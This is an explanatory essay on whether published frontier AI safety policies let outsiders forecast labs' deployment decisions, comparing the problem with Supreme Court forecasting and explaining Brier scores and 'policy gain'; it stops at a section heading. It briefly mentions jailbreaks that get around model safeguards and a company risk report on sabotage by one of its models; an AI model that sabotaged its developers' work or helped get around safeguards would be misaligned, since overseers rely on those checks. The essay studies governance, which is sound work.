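# Can outsiders predict frontier AI labs' deployment decisions from their published safety policies?

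## Published safety policies and the decisions they are meant to govern

A frontier AI safety policy is a public document that sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. The policies mainly concern severe harms, such as a model helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. Companies mostly handle lesser problems elsewhere. OpenAI, for instance, removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now deals with it through its general rules on model behaviour and political use.

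In much of these policies, companies commit not to release a model with a certain capability until certain protections are in place. A reader might therefore expect to be able to predict what a company will do with its next model. Forecasts can test whether outsiders can do this, and how well.

### What a policy contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of frontier AI safety policies in 2023 and has catalogued them since. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve policies and lists nine recurring parts, most of which form a single sequence of steps.

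A company starts from a threat model, meaning a plausible path from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. The three most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. For each threat, the company describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. The higher "Critical" threshold covers wholly new kinds of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards at that level during development as well as before release.

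The company next tests the model, in what companies call evaluations. Some are automated question sets, and others are exercises with human experts or novices. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, since a poor result may only mean that they prompted it badly. The company then compares the results with the threshold and concludes that the model has crossed it, has not, or may have. The company makes this threshold finding itself, and doing so usually takes judgment. Microsoft keeps its thresholds qualitative to stay flexible, while xAI and the coding company Magic rely more on benchmark scores.

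Crossing a threshold triggers two kinds of safeguards. One protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's filters. The other limits what users can get out of the model. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 plan with four layers of this second kind: access rules that vary by user, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring for misuse the filters missed, and a rapid response to newly found "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around the other protections).

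According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group may recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision on deployment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, has experts grade AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

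METR's count shows how widely companies had adopted each part by December 2025:

| Part of the policy | Policies that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company applies the policy | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
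| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out full capability in tests | 7 |

The capability thresholds and the conditions for halting deployment matter most to a forecaster, and only eight policies had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Cohere's and NVIDIA's had neither, so they are of little use for forecasting. The count is also generous, because METR records whether a policy includes each part, not how firmly the company commits to it.

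### From one policy to thirteen

Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with a trial version of its framework. Under its release rule, as METR quoted it in an earlier edition of the catalogue, OpenAI would deploy only models whose risk, with safeguards in place, scored "medium" or below. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024.

In the same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this passage as the starting point for comparing companies. Most of the remaining policies appeared within a year of the summit. By November 2025, the number of companies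 with a policy had more than doubled during the year to at least twelve, according to the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries (MLex, *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows*, 2025).

METR had listed all twelve policies by March 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026, so the number seems not to have changed for about a year and a half. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy on its website, bringing the total to at least thirteen (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, 2026).

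Several companies that signed in Seoul never fulfilled their commitments, or did so only in part. In December 2025, METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without a policy, including France's Mistral and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered on-device AI. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to publish a full policy.

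The companies that have policies keep rewriting them. Zhu found nine versions of Anthropic's, five of xAI's and four of Google DeepMind's. The latest version listed in METR's *Published company policies* is Anthropic's 3.4. A forecaster therefore has to consider which version will be in force at launch. The policies began as voluntary documents, but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them.

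### What counts as a deployment decision

A company that has finished a model has several options. It can publish the weights, after which anyone can copy the model, alter it and remove its protections. It can keep the weights private and offer the model to the public through an app or an API, which lets customers' own software send requests to the model. It can limit access to vetted users, release the model with some abilities switched off, or delay the release. It can also use the model only within the company, which is known as internal deployment.

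Anterola and colleagues put the difference between these options into a formula for the harm that a model could be expected to add through misuse:

expected harm under release condition *r* = *s*ᵣ × expected harm under public API access

The multiplier *s*ᵣ stands for exposure. It equals 1 for a public API, falls below 1 when the company restricts access, and can rise above 1 for published weights. Anterola and colleagues use illustrative guesses for these values and concede that the evidence is weakest on this point. Still, the formula shows why a company that finds its model has crossed a threshold need not choose between full release and none, since restricting access is itself a safeguard.

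DeepSeek's policy assesses downloadable weights separately from the service on its own website and API, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek tests candidates for open release without the protections that the service would add, and compares them in each risk area with models already available. If a model falls short of the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek may release the weights after the usual safety assessment. If it equals or exceeds that model, release also requires further analysis, mitigation and the approval of an ethics committee with at least seven members. For a model that matches the world's frontier, DeepSeek must also document a sufficient margin of safety. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a model as a service while the committee refuses to publish its weights, in which case a forecast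 of "release" would be right about the service but wrong about the weights.

A government can also overrule the company's decision. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, then released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public in June. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. Correctly predicting Anthropic's decision would therefore not have been enough to predict what customers could use a week later.

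Suppose a company promises strong safeguards for any model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, and its testers are unsure whether a new model can do so. The policy could allow any of four decisions. The company might treat the threshold as crossed and launch on schedule with filters on biology questions. It might give vetted laboratories the full model and the public a filtered one. It might delay the launch for two months to improve the filters while its own engineers use the model to write code. Or it might decide that the model is still some way below the threshold and launch with no new protections. Someone who predicted only that the public would get some version on schedule would be right in three of the four cases, without having learned anything from the policy.

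### The question, and who wants it answered

Testing whether a safety policy helps outsiders predict deployment decisions requires comparing forecasts made with and without it. Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities to the possible decisions the day before a company announces what it will do with a particular model. Only one has read the company's safety policy, but both know everything else that is public. The policy gain is how much closer the policy reader's forecast comes to what happens. It can be small even when both forecasters do well. For example, if a company releases nearly every model it finishes, anybody can look skilful by predicting release each time.

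Predicting deployment decisions from a policy differs from judging the policy's quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough assessment of the policies to date, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria, according to Zhu. A policy could score well and still leave the next release hard to predict, or score badly and make it easy to predict because the policy permits almost everything. Prediction also differs from checking compliance, since a company can comply with a vague policy in many ways. The Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. That is discouraging for a forecaster, but the institute compared leaders' public reassurances with their commercial conduct and lobbying, and did not try to predict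 particular releases.

Regulators have the most direct use for a reliable forecast. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the companies' own policies with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which signatories should base "go/no-go decisions" on whether they judge the risks acceptable. If regulators could predict which launches were likely to be close decisions, they could assign their limited staff to those launches and ask questions while the answers might still affect the outcome.

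Rival companies watch one another's releases because a competitor's decisions can affect their own. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, the others come under pressure to match it. OpenAI says it may adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company would have less reason to rush its own model if it were confident that its competitors would hold back a dangerous one.

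Customers would use forecasts of deployment decisions mostly for practical planning. A security firm planning a product around a model's hacking skills needs to know whether those skills will be available, available only after vetting, or disabled. Investors want to know whether a launch will be delayed, because that would postpone revenue. Researchers could use a record of forecasts to test whether the policies constrain what labs do, and outside testers could prepare for the models most likely to need scrutiny. The wider public is less likely to act on a single forecast, but it has an interest in whether a company's published promises help predict what the company will do.

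### What outsiders can see before a launch

Before a launch, an outsider can read the company's safety policy and its earlier versions, follow what the company's leaders say, and see what rivals have released. The most detailed evidence comes from system cards, in which companies report a model's tests and safeguards. A system card normally comes out with the model, too late to help predict its release, so forecasters have to work from earlier models' cards.

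System cards can contain real warnings. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. In February 2026 it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but the warnings gave readers reason to be less sure that it would reach the same conclusion about the next model.

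Risk reports, a newer source, present a company's argument about how dangerous its models are and how much its safeguards reduce that danger. Anthropic published one on sabotage by Opus 4.6, and version 3.0 of its policy, also from February 2026, commits it to publishing reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. These reports have their own schedule, so forecasters can receive them between launches.

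Outsiders do not see the new model's test results or any internal dispute over what those results meant. They may not know that the company's own staff have been using the model for weeks. Even after publication, they often cannot check a company's finding about whether the model reached a threshold because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, companies rely on internal tests that nobody else can run.

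Companies also differ greatly in how much they publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available at or before launch. The developers may have privately tested many of the models without published results, but a forecaster could not have known.

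## How court decisions are forecast, and what carries over

Forecasting court rulings poses much the same problem as forecasting AI launches. Forecasters have a published text and a record of past decisions, but they cannot observe the judges' deliberations. Researchers have scored forecasts of court rulings for more than twenty years, and their work shows what information helps a forecaster and how easily a flawed test can exaggerate accuracy.

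### Law as prediction

In 1897 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes proposed that law is a kind of prediction. He imagined a "bad man" who has no moral feelings about the law and only wants to know what the courts will do to him. For this person, the law is "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) reasons that if law is only what people can predict, then the worse their predictions are, the less the law means.

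The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that Holmes had left out the people who accept rules and use them to guide their own conduct. Judges are the clearest example. They cannot decide cases by predicting their own decisions. They need a reason to decide one way or the other, and the rule supplies it.

An investor who wants to know whether a launch will be delayed reads a lab's safety policy much as Holmes's bad man reads a statute. The staff who decide on the launch are in the position of Hart's judge, and may treat the policy as a reason to wait. If they do, reading the policy should improve an outsider's forecast. If they decide on commercial grounds and fit the policy to the decision afterwards, the outsider might forecast just as well from a list of past launches.

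### Models, experts and crowds

US Supreme Court decisions suit forecasting because nearly all the court's cases are appeals, which it decides by affirming or reversing a lower court's ruling. In a study published in 2004, Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared a statistical model's forecasts with those of legal experts for the term that began in October 2002. The model was a classification tree, which sorts cases through a series of branching questions. It used six facts about each case: the lower court it came from, the area of law, the type of party appealing, the type of party opposing the appeal, whether the lower court's ruling leaned left or right, and whether the appealing party made a constitutional claim. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 practising appellate lawyers, who forecast only cases in their own fields. They made their forecasts before oral argument, the hearing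 at which the justices question the lawyers.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2014), in *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, report that the tree got 75% of cases right and the experts 59%. On the votes of individual justices, however, they were almost level, at 66.7% for the tree and 67.9% for the experts. This can happen because a forecaster may get most of the votes in a case right and still miss the result, if the errors fall on the justices who decide the majority. Feldman (2026) makes this point about forecasts based on oral argument in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* When Ruger's team took the majority view among the experts who had forecast each case, their accuracy rose from 59% to 66%.

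The nine justices had served together since 1994, so the tree had an unusually long run of stable data to learn from, but it could not handle a new justice. Katz and colleagues designed their 2014 model to work for any period of the Court's history. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) extended the approach from six decades to two centuries. It used a random forest, which averages the answers of many classification trees, each grown on a random part of the data. For each term from 1816 to 2015, the forest learned only from earlier terms and then forecast the new one. Its inputs came from a database that legal scholars had coded by hand, not from the text of briefs or opinions. They included the parties, the issue, the court of origin, how often each justice had voted to reverse or had dissented, and how far the justice's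 record lay from the lower court's ruling on a left–right scale.

Katz and colleagues' model correctly forecast 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 votes. They compared it with three "null models", simple rules that need no knowledge of the case. The first, commonly used by court watchers, is to guess "reverse" every time. The Court reversed in 63% of cases over the last 35 terms of the study, so this rule would beat the 59% that Ruger's experts managed individually. But the Court reversed in only about 40% of cases over the whole two centuries, so the rule fails for most of its history. The second rule, guessing whichever outcome had been more common since the beginning, fails in recent terms because it would still predict "affirm" today. The most accurate of the three was to guess the more common outcome of the previous ten terms, which got 67.5% of cases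 right.

The forest therefore eliminated only about one in twelve of that rule's errors. This slightly understates the forest's value, because Katz and colleagues chose ten terms for the rule in hindsight. But the forest lost ground to both the ten-term rule and "always reverse" after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

Crowds of people have often done better than statistical models. Josh Blackman, one of the three researchers, launched FantasySCOTUS in 2009, an online league in which anyone can forecast the Court's cases. Its best players get up to 85% of cases right, as Blackman recalled in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026). That figure flatters the crowd, since the best of many players will be partly lucky. The league's combined forecast is a fairer measure, and Stiglitz set it beside the older models, which he re-ran on the term that began in October 2024:

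| Forecaster | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger and colleagues' method, simplified | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues' method | 68% | 75% |
| The same method, using only facts known at oral argument | 68% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's language model | 74% | 82% |

The crowd was far better than the simple rule at forecasting votes, but only three percentage points better at forecasting who won. Players could also read commentary and wait until just before the ruling, while Stiglitz's model had to make its forecasts when oral argument ended. The model's lead also calls for some caution because the test term had only 56 cases. Its 82% accuracy means 46 correct forecasts, against 41 for someone who guessed "reverse" every time.

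Forecasts of AI launches need the same comparison with a simple rule, such as "always release". The Court's history also shows that a base rate can change direction, so a forecaster has to decide how far back to count. Launches from 2023, when models were much weaker, may be of little use for predicting launches in 2027.

### When the answer leaks into the test

Some researchers report much higher accuracy than any in the table, up to 98% or 99%. Most of these results come from studies that use the text of judgments from other courts, and most suffer from leakage, meaning that the material used to "predict" a decision includes information from after it was made.

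In an influential early example from 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a model to identify, from the text of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states, whether the court had found a violation. According to Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court*, the data still contained passages in which the judges referred to the outcome, so the results were too optimistic. Removing such passages is fairly easy but does not fully solve the problem.

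A case begins when someone complains to the court that a state has violated their rights. If the complaint survives the first checks, the court may send the government a summary of the applicant's account and a list of questions, often years before it rules. The government replies, the court investigates, and the judges decide. They then publish a judgment that includes a section on the facts. Later, a researcher removes any mention of the verdict from that section and asks a model to predict the verdict from what is left.

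The judges already knew the outcome when they described the facts, and they had selected the facts that mattered to their ruling. The test is therefore not entirely fair, even though the model has not seen the case before. A lawyer advising a client before the hearing could not use the same text, because it would not exist yet.

Medvedeva and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving the same models two descriptions of the same cases: the early summary sent to the government and the facts section of the final judgment. The models were trained on cases decided up to 2018 and tested on 540 cases from 2019. The best model had an F-score of 0.92 with the facts section and 0.64 with the early summary. An F-score penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect score is 1. There was a gap in every test year from 2016 to 2019. In 2020 it almost disappeared because the scores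 on final judgments fell sharply, a drop the researchers could not explain.

Hindsight may explain only part of the gap. The early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the final judgment also reflects the government's reply and the court's own investigation, so some of the difference comes from real evidence that arrived later. The final text's greater length does not explain the gap, at least for the simplest model, which did about as well when the researchers cut that text to the length of the summary. The distinction hardly matters to a forecaster, who has neither the later evidence nor the hindsight in time.

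The early summaries helped only a little. In the 2019 test, guessing "violation" every time would have been right for 58% of cases, and the best model was right for 67%. In 2020, the same guess would have been right for 67%, and the best model was right for 65%. In most years, more advanced language models clearly beat a simple word-based model on final judgments, which contain traces of the decision, but they had no consistent advantage on the early summaries, where they had to forecast it.

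Medvedeva and McBride's *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023) distinguishes three tasks that researchers all called prediction, using names Medvedeva and other colleagues had proposed earlier. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in a judgment that states it. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting finished judgments by verdict, using the rest of the text. Outcome forecasting means predicting a decision using only information that existed before it. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12, about 7%, had data suitable for forecasting, and they reported scores between 56% and 79%.

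Leakage can also be harder to spot. Katz and colleagues included the time between oral argument and decision as an input to their model, because the Court tends to decide unanimous cases quickly. They argued that a forecaster can update as the days pass. That is reasonable for someone who keeps revising a forecast, but someone who must commit on the day of the argument cannot know how long the Court will take. When Stiglitz restricted the model to what was known at the time of argument, its accuracy was 73%, no better than always guessing "reverse".

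People who write a system card, like judges writing a judgment, already know the decision they have to explain. A researcher who "predicts" past launches from those models' system cards would therefore be categorising decisions rather than forecasting them. A fair test would use only information that was public before the launch was announced. If the forecaster is a language model, the researcher also has to make sure that its training data did not include information about the launch.

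### What language models add

Stiglitz's model shows what can be gained by reading the case file. He took Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model from Meta, and trained it further on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case, the model received information from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. He excluded the whole 2024 term from training because cases from the same term share influences, such as the public mood and relations among the justices. Training on some 2024 cases would have given the model information about the term it was supposed to forecast.

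The model also gives probabilities, so a reader can tell confident forecasts from uncertain ones. Its Brier score for votes was 0.17. This is the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is certain of reversal every time, which is a weak baseline. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal would have scored about 0.23, and the model improves on that by about a quarter.

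General-purpose language models can forecast court cases without special training. In work that Stiglitz cites, Amit Haim and colleagues tested several on the 2023 term. The models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, slightly worse than human crowds. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. They concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of their accuracy on votes reflected the Court's ordinary ideological alignment. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. An informal test in Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* had a similar result. Given the briefs for the 2024 term, a popular model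 predicted unanimous rulings in 21% of cases, while the true figure was 42%. Much stronger models have since been released and may do better.

Language models sometimes predict outcomes that human observers miss. After oral argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police use of phone-location records, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to side with the police. The National Law Review published a small experiment in which three commercial legal AI tools all forecast a reversal, which would favour the defendant, Okello Chatrie. Feldman writes that the Court later ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search, which surprised some observers. This is only one case, though, and the tools disagreed about the vote.

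Understanding a rule is also different from knowing how people will apply it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a legal case to decide and varied both the precedent and how sympathetic a party was. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas professional judges in the same experiment responded to sympathy. Prompting the model to behave more like a human judge did not help. A forecaster who gives a language model a safety policy and asks what the company will do next could run into the same problem, because the model may work out what the policy requires rather than what the company's leaders will choose.

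### Did the law do the predicting?

The older models used hardly any legal information. Ruger's decision tree used the area of law and whether there was a constitutional claim, but nothing about the arguments. Katz and colleagues' model relied heavily on the past behaviour of the justices and the lower courts. In the 2024 term, neither method clearly beat "always reverse" at predicting which side would win. That rule does well mainly because the Court tends to take cases it is inclined to reverse.

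Adding the briefs and transcripts seems to improve forecasts, but these documents mix legal content with other information. A brief sets out the relevant law and also shows who is suing whom. A transcript records the legal questions and the justices' attitudes towards each side. Stiglitz isolated the effect of oral argument by training one version of his model with the transcripts and one without. The transcripts considerably improved forecasts for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, but made almost no difference for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. Measuring the policy gain requires the same kind of comparison, between forecasts made with and without the safety policy.

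Individual cases suggest that the legal text can matter even when the judges' records suggest a different vote. In *Thompson v. United States*, the Court considered a conviction under a law against false statements. Stiglitz's model predicted that Alito and Thomas would uphold it, probably because they are usually sceptical of criminal defendants. They voted to reverse, and the Court held that the law covers false statements but not merely misleading ones. A forecaster who had paid more attention to the law's wording, and to the two justices' commitment to following it, might have predicted their votes correctly.

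Forecasting success also varied by subject. Stiglitz's model was right in 11 of 12 cases about judicial power but only 6 of 10 about criminal procedure. He suggests that judges may have more discretion in areas of law that are hard to predict, but warns that the numbers are small and other explanations are possible. A similar comparison for AI companies might show that a policy's biology clauses are better predictors of deployment decisions than its clauses on automated research, but there haven't been enough launches to make one.

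Supreme Court cases are a hard test of how well legal text predicts decisions, because most easy cases never reach the Court. When the law is clear, the side that would lose has good reason to settle or give up. The cases that remain often involve conflicting precedents or legal provisions. Studies of these cases therefore miss much of the law's influence, because clear law keeps many disputes from arising. Launches of AI models include easy cases as well as hard ones. When a model is far below every threshold, the policy correctly implies that the company may release it, but a forecaster could predict the release from the base rate alone. To learn whether the policy text improves forecasts, a forecaster has to look at launches where the company could plausibly have decided either way.

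### From courts to companies

The first obstacle is the small number of cases. Katz and colleagues gave their model a 25-year learning period before its first forecast, and it needed several more decades of cases before it consistently beat the ten-term rule. Stiglitz had about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes, and describes even this as relatively little data. AI safety policies go back only to 2023, and just eight have the clauses a forecaster needs most. A launch also produces only one company decision, while a Supreme Court case produces up to nine votes. Nobody can reliably train a statistical model on so few examples. Forecasters can still count how comparable launches turned out and adjust the result by judgment. They can also pool their estimates, as Ruger's experts did with some success.

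Court forecasters also have a public case file. Before the Supreme Court rules, anyone can read the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. The most important evidence about an AI launch, the new model's test results, is usually private until the launch. The European human rights cases are a closer parallel, because forecasters had only a summary of one side's account. Using those summaries, the models in Medvedeva and colleagues' three main tests were right in 60% to 68% of cases. Outsiders forecasting an AI launch often have even less to use, because the previous model's system card covers the evidence for an earlier launch.

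The Supreme Court publishes its list of pending cases and normally decides them by early summer. AI companies have no such list or deadline. If a company quietly shelves a model, outsiders may never learn that there was a decision to forecast. The public record will then make companies look more willing to release their models than they are, and any base rate for releases drawn from it will be too high. Questions with a date, such as whether a named company will release a model by the end of March, avoid part of this problem. But the answers depend on the company's engineering schedule as well as its judgment about safety.

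Court outcomes are easier to score than deployment decisions, but Katz and colleagues still had to put about 15% of votes into a third category, "other", for recusals and unusual rulings. A company can combine several kinds of release for one model, so forecasters need to define the possible outcomes before the announcement. Otherwise, someone who predicted "a cautious release" could claim success after almost any launch.

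Courts and AI companies both publish reasons, but courts usually reveal more about who held them. Signed opinions and dissents let forecasters study each justice separately. Stiglitz points out that courts could make themselves harder to predict by leaving opinions unsigned or suppressing dissents, as the European Court of Justice does. A system card is closer to an unsigned opinion without dissents. It gives the company's account of its tests and safeguards, but usually reveals little about who disagreed or how close the decision was. An outsider can learn the company's habits from a series of cards, but will find it harder to tell what would change if a particular executive left.

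Precedent also makes court decisions more regular, and companies largely lack an equivalent. Lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court's rulings, and the justices are expected to explain themselves when they depart from an earlier decision. An AI company has no general duty to treat its next model as it treated the last one, and it can rewrite its policy, as companies often do. A company's past decisions may still help predict its next ones for practical reasons. Once it has built filters for one model, keeping them for the next takes relatively little extra work, and removing them could be embarrassing.

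Judges are also meant to be independent of the parties, and they do not earn more when one side wins. An AI company judges its own model and then profits from the launch. There is usually no opposing party to argue for delay and no higher court to hear an appeal. This may make the decisions easier to forecast, since commercial pressure mostly favours release, but it means the policy explains less of the outcome. When the policy and the company's commercial interests both favour a launch, outsiders cannot tell from that launch whether the staff use the policy as Hart's judge uses a rule. The informative launches are those where following the policy would lose the company money, time or customers.

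## How the predictability of a policy can be measured

A policy is predictable to the extent that people who have read it can forecast what the company will do. Existing methods for scoring forecasts apply to AI launches with little change. Measuring how much the policy contributed to a forecast's accuracy is harder, because forecasters also know what rivals have released, how the company handled its last model and how often launches go ahead.

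### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, which Stiglitz used for court votes. For each launch *i*, the forecaster gives a probability *p*ᵢ that it will go ahead. The outcome *y*ᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Over *N* launches:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. If the true probability is *p* and a forecaster announces *q*, the expected score is

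(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. The second term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which a forecaster can reduce only by learning something new. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, gives forecasters no incentive to report their exact belief, because a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises against using accuracy as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

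The log score is the usual alternative:

Log score = (1/*N*) × Σ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

The log score is never above zero, and higher is better. It differs from the Brier score most in how it treats confident mistakes. If a company delays a launch, a forecaster who gave an on-time launch a 90% chance gets a log score of −2.3 and one who gave it 99% gets −4.6, although their Brier scores are close, at 0.81 and 0.98. A wrong forecast of 100% gets a log score of minus infinity. The log score therefore suits a reader who worries about rare surprises, but one careless forecast can decide a whole comparison.

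A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often things happen. Of the launches to which they give an 80% chance, about 80% should go ahead. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know almost nothing, as Paleka and colleagues illustrate with the election of a pope. Someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them wins. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This observer is less well calibrated, since one in five favourites won rather than one in ten, but the forecast is more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the observer's forecast ahead of the uniform one, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

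A Brier score means little without a baseline. Skill is the share of the baseline's score that a forecaster removes:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A skill of 0 means the forecaster did only as well as the baseline, 1 means the forecasts were perfect, and a negative number means the forecaster did worse than the baseline.

### Policy gain

With Brier scores, the definition of policy gain becomes:

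Policy gain = Brier score without the policy − Brier score with the policy

A positive gain means that reading the policy helped. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides the theory behind this kind of measure. It defines the usable information in a text as the improvement in expected log score when a particular class of predictor sees it. The class matters because predictors differ in what they can do with the same text. For example, a computer with unlimited power could decode an intercepted message and learn the enemy's plans, but an ordinary reader would learn nothing from it.

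A virologist may learn much more than an investor from a policy's threshold for help with biological weapons. Policy gain therefore depends on the reader as well as the policy, and a study should report it separately for different kinds of reader. A plain-language guide could also raise the gain without adding any facts, by making the policy's contents usable to more readers.

In Xu and colleagues' theory, extra information never makes predictions worse, because they assume that a predictor can always ignore it, but real readers sometimes fail to. Someone who takes a strict clause about pausing at face value might keep forecasting delays that never happen. The policy gain would then be negative, meaning that the text had misled its readers.

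### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, ten models are due for launch, and the companies launch eight on schedule and delay two. One forecaster knows only that 80% of launches go ahead on schedule, and gives each model a 0.8 probability of doing so. A second forecaster also knows this rate, but has read the companies' safety policies as well.

| Launches | Outcome | Forecast without policy | Forecast with policy | Squared error without | Squared error with |
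|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | Released | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.04 each | 0.01 each |
| One | Released | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| One | Delayed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| One | Delayed | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Average of all ten | | | | 0.160 | 0.088 |

The policy gain is 0.160 − 0.088 = 0.072, and the policy reader's skill is 1 − 0.088/0.160 = 0.45. The log score also improves, from −0.50 to −0.30. Like the person who gave every cardinal 1%, the forecaster without the policy is perfectly calibrated but gives every launch the same probability.

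A skill of 0.45 sounds impressive, but two-thirds of the improvement comes from a single launch, the delayed one to which the policy reader gave 0.4. Had the reader said 0.9 there as well, the gain would have fallen to 0.007. A *t* statistic compares the average gain with how much it varies from launch to launch. The gains have a standard deviation of 0.157, so:

*t* = 0.072 ÷ (0.157/√10) ≈ 1.45

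With ten launches, *t* would have to exceed about 2.26 to pass the usual 5% test, so this gain could easily be luck. The number of launches needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size is roughly

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.157 ÷ 0.072]² ≈ 38

If eight companies each made two comparable launches a year, collecting 38 launches would take almost two and a half years, and the companies would probably rewrite their policies in the meantime. Recruiting more forecasters would average out the differences between them but would not increase the number of launches.

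The example also gives the baseline forecaster an unfair advantage. The 80% comes from the same ten launches being forecast, so nobody could have known it beforehand. The base rate has to come from earlier launches. If 19 of the previous 20 had gone ahead, the baseline forecast would have been 0.95 and its Brier score about 0.18, and the policy reader would have looked even better by comparison. A study should fix its baseline in advance, including how many past launches to count.

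### When companies release almost everything

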